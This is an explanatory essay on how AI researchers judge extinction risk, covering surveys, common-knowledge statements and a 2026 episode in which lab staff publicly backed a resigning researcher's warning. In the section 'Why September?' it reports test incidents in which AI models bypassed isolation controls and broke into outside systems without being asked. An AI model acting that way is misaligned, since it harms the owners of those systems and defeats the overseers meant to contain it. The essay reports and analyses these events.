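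Probably only about half the audience at a conference in 2023 put the risk near zero, so a speaker who assumed that almost everyone did would have misjudged the other half. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, meaning extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. She argues that researchers' guesses can refute this assumption even if the guesses are poor forecasts.

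Field measured attitudes instead of probabilities. Of the 111 experts who replied, about a tenth of those invited, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 121%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. Someone can consistently think the danger deserves attention and find the loudest warnings exaggerated. AI safety researchers, most of whom Field recruited through a fellowship programme, made up 9% of the sample. Leaving them out would lower the 78% by little more than two points, even if all of them had agreed.

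A much larger survey seemed to find far less concern. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses that their team at University College London collected in June and July 2024. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 written answers into categories. Only 3.4% of the answers concerned existential risk. The most common categories were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). The team concluded that public debate gives extinction more prominence than most researchers do.

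Grace and the UCL team, O'Donovan and colleagues, disagree about whose method is better. Grace prefers hers partly because 15% of the researchers she contacted in 2023 took part, compared with 4% for UCL. The UCL team gives its own response rate as 7.6%. It invited 99,516 people, and the 7.6% counts the 7,595 who started the survey, while the figure of about 4% counts only the 4,260 responses in the final analysis. Either rate is low enough that the people who replied could differ substantially from those who didn't.

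### How 3% and 78% can both be right

The surveys seem to conflict only if they all measured the same thing, and they didn't.

| Survey | What respondents had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Whether a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war is plausible | 36% agreed |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | How likely extinction or a similar outcome is | Median of 5% or 10%; 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least 10% |
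| Field | Whether technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 78% agreed |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | Which one thing worries them most | 3.4% of answers concerned existential risk |

A researcher might put the chance of extinction at 10% and the chance that AI propaganda will damage elections at 95%. This person considers a catastrophe plausible, belongs to the large minority who give extinction at least a 10% chance, and wants technical researchers to take the danger seriously. But when the UCL team asks for their greatest worry, they may well name propaganda, because it is almost certain and has already begun. If every researcher thought this way, Field would have found 100% agreement even though nobody told the UCL team that they worried most about extinction.

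Asking for one worry also spread the answers across many categories, and even the most common reached only about a tenth. The UCL team counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk (3.4%), although a person who fears losing control of AI may fear extinction as a result. Together the four categories cover at most 10.4%, since an answer could belong to more than one. Some answers in the first three had little to do with catastrophe, so the share of researchers who worried most about extinction or loss of control is probably between 3.4% and 10.4%.

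The AI Impacts question covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and Grace concedes that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the probability respondents had in mind. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and gives them no chance to describe the risk in other terms. Their open question avoids that problem, but it can't show how seriously people take a danger they didn't name.

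Headlines based on these surveys can cause pluralistic ignorance. A worried researcher who reads that only 3% of colleagues care most about extinction may feel almost alone, while an unworried one may feel outnumbered after reading that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The surveys don't support either conclusion.

Lab staff are a small part of every sample. About 18 of Field's respondents (16%) worked in industry, and 23% of UCL's worked in either industry or government. Field's industry respondents were somewhat more likely than academics to call the risks overstated, and UCL found that researchers at companies were more likely to think the public worries too much. But industry includes thousands of companies that use AI for ordinary products, and Anthropic is not typical of them.

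### Did effective-altruist money shape the questions?

Some critics suspect that AI Impacts designed its questions to please funders connected with effective altruism, who would welcome evidence that researchers fear extinction. Grace answers that she has little reason to please anyone because money for this kind of work has been easy to find. Much of the money she raises for the surveys goes to respondents, whom she pays about $50 each so that people with no strong interest in the subject also reply. She thinks it would be weird to spend $100,000 on reducing a bias and then feel obliged to reintroduce it.

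This is a good answer to the charge that someone skewed the results for money. It is less convincing against the milder suspicion that the organisers already agreed with their funders that extinction was the question to ask, and so had no need to please them. O'Donovan and colleagues make a related complaint when they describe AI Impacts as an organisation focused on existential risk. But an interest in extinction explains only why the question was included, and respondents were free to answer 0%.

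Grace's stronger evidence shows that committed safety researchers can't have produced the median estimate for extinction or severe disempowerment by answering in large numbers. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the extinction questions. Only 10.3% of all respondents called the social effects of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest. Among those who had given the subject "very little" or "a little" thought, the median was still 5%.

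People who have hardly thought about a danger may still say 5% because it sounds suitably cautious. Grace replies that someone whose real estimate was one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1%. She also notes that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher answers. This makes it harder to dismiss 5% as a misunderstanding about percentages, though it doesn't make 5% a reliable forecast.

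Some sceptics may have refused to take part. In 2024 Grace invited people who had declined the survey to explain why. Twelve replied, and two said they declined partly because they disliked what such research might lead to, such as more attention to long-term risks at the expense of present problems. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to show how common that attitude is. If it is common, the surveys overstate concern, because the researchers who most dislike talk of extinction are missing from them.

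### Making concern common knowledge

Learning that others are worried may not be enough to make someone speak. Suppose each of the 60 silent people in the research group reads at home that 60% of the group shares their concern. They may still say nothing the next day, because each suspects that the others haven't read it and still expect everyone to be calm. They need common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows a fact and knows that the others know it too. Reading the result aloud at a group meeting would create it.

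NLP researchers already knew that AGI was controversial. Michael and colleagues hoped that publishing their survey would show these researchers that their colleagues knew it too. But anonymous surveys provide only numbers. From a public list of names, a worried researcher can also learn whom to talk to and see that respected people are willing to risk their reputations.

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence about extinction. In a short introduction, the organisers wrote that people could find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. They wanted to overcome that difficulty and to create common knowledge of how many experts took those risks seriously. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had until then expressed their concern only in private. He told The New York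 Times that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only a handful of doomers.

Hendrycks was describing pluralistic ignorance. The NLP survey from a year earlier gives his claim little support, because its respondents correctly guessed, on average, that more than a third of their colleagues thought a catastrophe plausible. But the respondents were mostly academics, and calling a catastrophe "plausible" is a weak claim. Researchers could have known that many colleagues would say this anonymously without suspecting that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would sign a statement containing the word "extinction".

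The statement was short so that people who disagreed about almost everything else could sign it, but this meant that readers learned very little about what each signatory believed. Someone with a p(doom) of 2% could honestly sign it, and so could someone with 80%. The executives' signatures were also less reassuring to worried researchers who suspected that the statement was marketing.

Talk of catastrophe became more respectable after 2023, but it is hard to say how much the statement contributed, because GPT-4 and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google had also given researchers new reasons to speak. The Center could have measured the effect by asking researchers, before and after publication, whether they were worried and how many of their colleagues they thought were. If only their guesses about colleagues had changed, that would have been good evidence that the statement corrected a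 misjudgment.

Some signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" had the same aim in 2026. In the comments that akrolsmir copied, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination as AI speeds up research. Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at labs in China and the United States see that everyone else also thinks "we need to slow this down". David Clyde of OpenAI, who feared every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown, thought showing broad agreement was a valuable step.

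They wanted common knowledge to change what companies do, which is harder than changing what people say. A worried researcher may speak up once they learn that colleagues agree. A company that knows its rivals are worried may still not slow down, because it would lose ground if they didn't slow down too. It would also need a way to check that the others were keeping to any agreement. Schulman wanted the labs to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved.

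Klingner also read more agreement into the letter than it contained, since the signatories had asked only for a way to slow down. A colleague who took Klingner's comment as a summary of the letter would overestimate how alarmed the signatories were.

The length of the list could mislead people in the same direction. An Anthropic employee who put the risk at 1% would have seen hundreds of colleagues' signatures on the first day and might have decided to keep that estimate private. But Trask estimated that about nine-tenths of the company's staff had not signed. They may have agreed with the letter, disagreed or not yet read it, so the employee with the low estimate could have been in the majority.

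## What happened when lab staff spoke under their own names in September 2026?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that senior people in the industry admitted more fear in private than in the press. Within two days several researchers had backed him under their own names, most of whom still worked at the companies he had criticised.

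### The resignation and the replies

Coxon thought OpenAI and Anthropic had different faults, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to act responsibly. He thought both companies' safety work was inadequate under such competitive pressure, though *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that he did not dismiss it as fake. He said he was leaving the industry.

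In the third post, Coxon wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade ends. He added that many executives and senior researchers choose their words for the press "to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear privately. This is direct testimony that lab staff understate their concern to journalists, but he did not name these people or quote what they had told him, so nobody can compare their private words with their public ones.

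Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied 83 minutes later that Coxon was correct. He put the risk that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) reproduced his post and several others with their times, and the exact delays below are calculated from those times.

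| Speaker | Employer and role | Delay after Coxon's third post | Main point | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic, leads alignment science | 1 hour 23 minutes | Extinction risk above 10% within a decade | "I personally think" |
| Jason Wolfe | OpenAI, technical staff | 4 hours 38 minutes | The pace is "frankly terrifying" | Did not know his probability of "literal extinction" |
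| Anna Wang | Anthropic, technical staff; formerly Google DeepMind | 16 hours 11 minutes | Coxon's view is "a common sentiment amongst my peers" | Wrote in a personal capacity |
| Drake Thomas | Anthropic, technical staff | 21 hours 20 minutes | Would give up his shares for a 1% better chance of survival | Only "expected" that many colleagues would do the same |
| Samuel Marks | Anthropic, leads the Cognitive Oversight team | By the next day | AI developers believe AI could cause extinction | Wrote in a personal capacity |
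| Alex Turner | Left Google DeepMind in June | Within two days | Many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone | Spoke of "many", not all |

The replies supported Coxon on the danger but not on every detail. He had written about the end of the decade, 2030, while Hubinger's figure covers the period to 2036. Wolfe agreed that AI could go badly in several ways but did not commit to a claim about extinction. None of the posts that Zeteo and Nolan quote gave an example of an executive softening a remark for the press.

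Marks came closest to supporting that part of the testimony. He wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", so senior staff would have the most to hide if they wanted to sound calm. He also wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals, and that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". But his remark about seniority is one person's impression. Many senior people at Anthropic joined early, when the company had little to offer except its concern with safety, so they may have been more worried from the start.

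Some accounts slightly overstated the support from inside the company. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) counts Joe Benton, who called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", among Anthropic's safety researchers. Benton had left in August, so he had less to lose by agreeing.

The companies said little at first. Anthropic told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", and OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets, according to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). On 13 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a CNN interview that he and Coxon agreed on far more than they disputed. But Coxon had suggested that safety might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, whereas Amodei wrote that slowing the pace did not mean halting training.

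### How different audiences responded

By 13 September Coxon's first post had 169 million views. Jan Leike's announcement of his resignation from OpenAI in May 2024, in which he also accused the company of neglecting safety, had about 6 million, and Mrinank Sharma's announcement of his resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million. paddo thinks the replies made the difference, because a resignation is one person's claim until a current employee confirms it. Lichtenberg suggests that the audience had also changed. Polls showed American opinion turning against data centres in February and March 2026, so by September many people were ready to hear bad news about the industry.

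Axios reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as either "a nightmare communications gaffe" or calculated fear marketing before Anthropic's share sale. These readings conflict, because Anthropic would have wanted to prevent a gaffe but encourage marketing. Neither includes the simpler possibility that Hubinger was answering a question about what he believed. Axios pointed out that influential figures had given similar estimates for years. Elon Musk, for example, had put the risk as high as 20%.

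Zeteo took the warnings seriously but criticised the researchers for giving them so late. It wrote that they had agreed with Coxon "as if they had long known the dangers and had been holding it in", and asked, "what took you all so long?" It mocked Wang for claiming to write in a personal capacity after naming two employers, and asked whether Thomas and his colleagues would really give up their shares once the sale made them rich. Researchers who spoke out could therefore draw criticism even from people who were already worried about AI.

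Coxon also disappointed journalists who wanted evidence of wrongdoing. Forlini (2026) complained in a Fortune commentary, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, that Coxon named no dangerous project or negligent leader, shared no documents and did not tell the public what to do. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said that Coxon had revealed no non-public information about either company. The complaint about evidence is fair, but Coxon did suggest a remedy, a temporary ban, although he gave no details of how it would work.

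Forlini also saw an advantage in Coxon's vagueness. If he had published internal documents, colleagues might have thought they needed documents of their own before speaking. Because he only described his fears, they could describe theirs without having to prove misconduct. She also credited him with giving up his Anthropic shares, which made it harder to accuse him of profiting from the warning.

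Other writers ridiculed Jacob Coxon. The Information's *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw* disparaged him as a "doomsayer" in its headline. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, called the prediction of extinction "absolutely preposterous" and said that Coxon was "huffing the fumes from the AI psychosis factory". Approval from colleagues had not ended the older kind of penalty, in which critics attack the speaker's sanity.

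The US government was dismissive. A senior Pentagon official rejected the warning as a "doom loop" (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*). When asked on 10 September whether he had concerns about human extinction, President Trump answered, "No, I don't have any." He was worried about losing to China, which he thought the United States led by about a year (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). A lab employee who wanted to please the administration had a clear reason to say less about the risk.

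Legislators gave the speakers more encouragement. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, who was already working on a bill to pause AI development, arranged a briefing for senators. In Britain a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning "out-of-control" model development. The European Commission called for global rules.

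Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano gave scientific support to an Anthropic researcher's warning about human extinction. Christiano had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and people to make it safe. He now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). By his own account, his beliefs had changed, so his statement is weak evidence that he had been concealing alarm.

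Computer security specialists were calmer. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall that the incidents so far had generally been security incidents. He declined to predict the future and admitted that alignment looked much harder than his own work. Speaking under his own name, he took the recent events seriously without endorsing or mocking the extinction warning.

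### What happened to the speakers

Coxon's losses were the clearest. He left Anthropic two months before his first shares would have vested, and he told an interviewer that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, reported that several factions attacked Coxon using details of his online account and his personal life. Lambert thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he thought Coxon was sincere and the attacks useless.

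Coxon gained a much larger audience too. He appeared on television the day after he resigned, and he told TIME that he hoped to do public work like that of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. A reputation for alarm helps someone who wants to do that kind of work.

None of the coverage reports that Anthropic or OpenAI punished Hubinger, Wang, Wolfe, Thomas or Marks. After Amodei said he mostly agreed with Coxon, Anthropic would have found it awkward to discipline employees who had said the same. But most of the coverage appeared within a week of the posts, and lost invitations or rejected job applications would take longer to show.

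By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Robinson was criticising how the company worked, so his resignation provides little evidence about whether outsiders' ridicule or approval affected what he said about extinction.

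### Had they been hiding their views?

The speed of the replies is good evidence that the beliefs were not new. Hubinger could hardly have gone from thinking extinction very unlikely to giving it a probability above 10% in the 83 minutes after reading a few posts with no new technical argument. Wang, who had worked at two leading labs, described the fear as common among her peers. Turner wrote that preventing such a disaster had been "literally my day job".

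However, people can hold a belief for years without hiding it. How quickly people spoke is also weaker evidence if some of them had prepared. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, so he had planned the announcement with its reporters. Lambert suspects Coxon also told AI safety groups beforehand and asked them to spread the message. He mentions established researchers who knew about the planned resignation, but does not say whether Hubinger was one of them. Lambert considers this normal publicity, not a conspiracy, and nobody seems to have expected so many readers.

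The forum record is stronger evidence against the idea that lab staff had suddenly revealed hidden views. In an online discussion among people interested in AI safety, apparently from 2023, one participant claimed that nobody in the industry seemed to think they were writing their own death warrant. Another replied that Hubinger had been at 80% about a year earlier and Daniel Kokotajlo at 65% about two years earlier. Kokotajlo gave a similar figure, 70%, after he left OpenAI, so leaving seems to have made little difference to his estimate. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, had also written that some people there were very pessimistic, others were optimistic, and they debated the question a good deal.

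Anyone who followed such forums already knew that Hubinger was deeply worried, but most of the 40 million people who saw his post in September did not. He may have been entirely open with specialists for years while the general public heard nothing from him, in which case the post would look to them like a sudden confession. Nothing in the forum record suggests preference falsification, which would mean that he stated a view he didn't hold.

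Coxon's narrower claim was about what people tell the press. Hubinger's forum posts don't refute it, since a researcher can be frank on a forum and guarded with a reporter. The best-documented example is Amodei's reply to Anderson Cooper, which Nate Soares criticised as evasive. A similar complaint dates from 2017, when a member of the safety community, drawing on private correspondence with researchers, objected that an effective-altruist guide gave lower probabilities of catastrophe than most specialists did. Safety advocates wrote that guide, so the risk may have been understated even to an audience that expects concern.

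Investigators could test Coxon's claim by comparing each researcher's forum posts and press interviews from before September, using answers to the same question from the same year. If the forum figures were regularly higher, researchers were either softening their language for reporters or exaggerating for the forum. An anonymous survey could help show which.

In the forum discussion, a sceptic argued that alignment researchers' alarm proves little because people who already fear AI choose that work, much as most theologians believe in God. Someone who became alarmed while making models more capable would be a better witness. Coxon seemed to fit that description because he had worked on pretraining, but there is also a question about whom he had been listening to.

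Goertzel (2026), an AI researcher hostile to effective altruism, disputes this in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*. He reports that Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for political technology, in 2021 and received a scholarship the next year from Good Ventures, the foundation behind Open Philanthropy. His claim about the scholarship relies on another organisation's reading of the foundation's filings, and he admits that the records of individual recipients no longer seem to be public.

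If Goertzel is right, Coxon was probably worried before he joined a lab. His fear could still be sincere, and Goertzel thinks it is. But worried colleagues may have been more likely than relaxed ones to confide in him, so he may have overestimated how common their fears were. He also spent little time at Anthropic (reports range from six weeks to four months), so much of what he knew about the industry must have come from OpenAI.

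Zeteo's list has the same bias because it was a list of people sounding the alarm. Lab researchers who disagreed with Coxon had little reason to tell a hostile public that they were comfortable with their work. Lambert believes that a substantial group of frontier lab employees share Coxon's views but is not sure they are a majority.

### Hubinger's 80% and his "more than 10%"

The record does not show that Hubinger became much less worried, or that he gave the public a far lower number than he had given his friends, because the two estimates may have answered different questions. The forum participant who reported the 80% called it a p(doom) but did not say what question Hubinger had answered. It could have been about extinction, or about any permanent loss of human control. The participant also mentioned no deadline and no assumption about what people would do to prevent the disaster. In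 September, Hubinger specified the death of all humans within the next decade.

A researcher's risk estimate can depend heavily on which outcome is being estimated, as Christiano's did in 2023. In AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, an anonymous researcher on a major lab's alignment team gave a 25% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 and an 85% chance that it permanently disempowers humanity by then.

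Suppose, for illustration, that Hubinger's 80% meant permanent disempowerment with no deadline, and that he thought extinction made up the same share of the danger as the anonymous researcher did. He would then put the chance of extinction at 80% × 25/85, or about 24%. If he expected half of that risk to fall within the next decade, his estimate for the decade would be about 12%. He could therefore have said "more than 10%" in 2026 without having changed his mind.

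"More than 10%" is also only a lower limit. If Hubinger's real figure was 60%, the sentence that frightened millions of people was an understatement, perhaps so that strangers would believe him. Nothing in the record shows that he deliberately understated his estimate, and he may equally have become less worried since 2022, when he seems to have given the 80% figure. Someone would have to ask him today for his probabilities of extinction and of permanent disempowerment, each within ten years and with no time limit, to find out.

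### Why September?

The security incidents of July 2026 gave researchers a new reason to worry. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. That month Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. Coxon told Wired that events like these had helped prompt him to speak, though he thought the problem was broader. Marks also cited them, stressing that nobody had asked the models to do it.

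The incidents could also have made it easier for researchers to express an old fear, that an AI system might escape human control. They could now point to a break-in, whereas before July they had to defend a prediction that critics could call science fiction. In July Anthropic mainly blamed mistakes in how it had set up the tests. In the week of Coxon's resignation, after finding a fourth case, it put more emphasis on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness, so an employee who blamed the models was now closer to the company's published account.

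The approaching share sale, for which Anthropic had filed confidentially in June, is a less convincing explanation for the posts. Anthropic would have gained little by having its head of alignment science announce that it had no plan for controlling superintelligence, even if it hoped to impress investors with the power of its technology. Coxon had given up his shares, but Thomas and his colleagues still held theirs, and an alarming post could have cost them money if it frightened investors or provoked regulators. The sale probably did more to attract journalists, because a warning from inside a company about to go public made a better story.

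Safety in numbers fits the episode better. Hubinger held a senior post, and once he had agreed with Coxon, a junior colleague could do so at less risk. Wolfe's post quoted Hubinger's, which suggests that Hubinger at least prompted it. Wang and Turner quoted Coxon instead, although they may have seen Hubinger's reply first. Lab staff had also begun to speak out before September. More than a thousand lab employees had signed the July letter. Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay in which he called the race towards self-improving AI risky and supported binding rules to slow it down.

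The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the episode a preference cascade, meaning that people revealed views they had kept to themselves as others revealed theirs. Lichtenberg considers a less flattering possibility, which Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein named an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. Some may copy the crowd instead of relying on their own judgement, so people can appear to agree more than they do. Either process would produce a rapid series of similar posts. Hubinger's forum record shows that he, at least, was not copying Coxon. Comparable evidence for Wang, Wolfe and Thomas would have to come from what they wrote before September.

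Some researchers may also have felt pressure to join in. Coxon asked lab staff whether they should put their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'", which made silence look like a moral failure. Lambert and his friends outside OpenAI and Anthropic find that people at the labs, especially Anthropic, work with a "religious energy", and he thinks this environment distorts their judgement of technical progress. He also thinks many of them overrate how far AI can improve itself, partly because their earlier bets on AI succeeded when most people doubted them. On his account, they are sincerely mistaken rather than exaggerating to please colleagues.

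The hedges are some evidence against strong pressure. Wolfe declined to give a probability of extinction when replying to a post that contained one, and nobody in the coverage seems to have criticised him for it. If colleagues had been enforcing a common line, he would have found it easier to repeat Hubinger's number. But people who felt pressure and resisted it by staying silent would not appear in a collection of posts. Lambert expected the episode to make their position harder, because it left only "a very narrow path" for someone who believes AI is dangerous but does not expect it to cause extinction.
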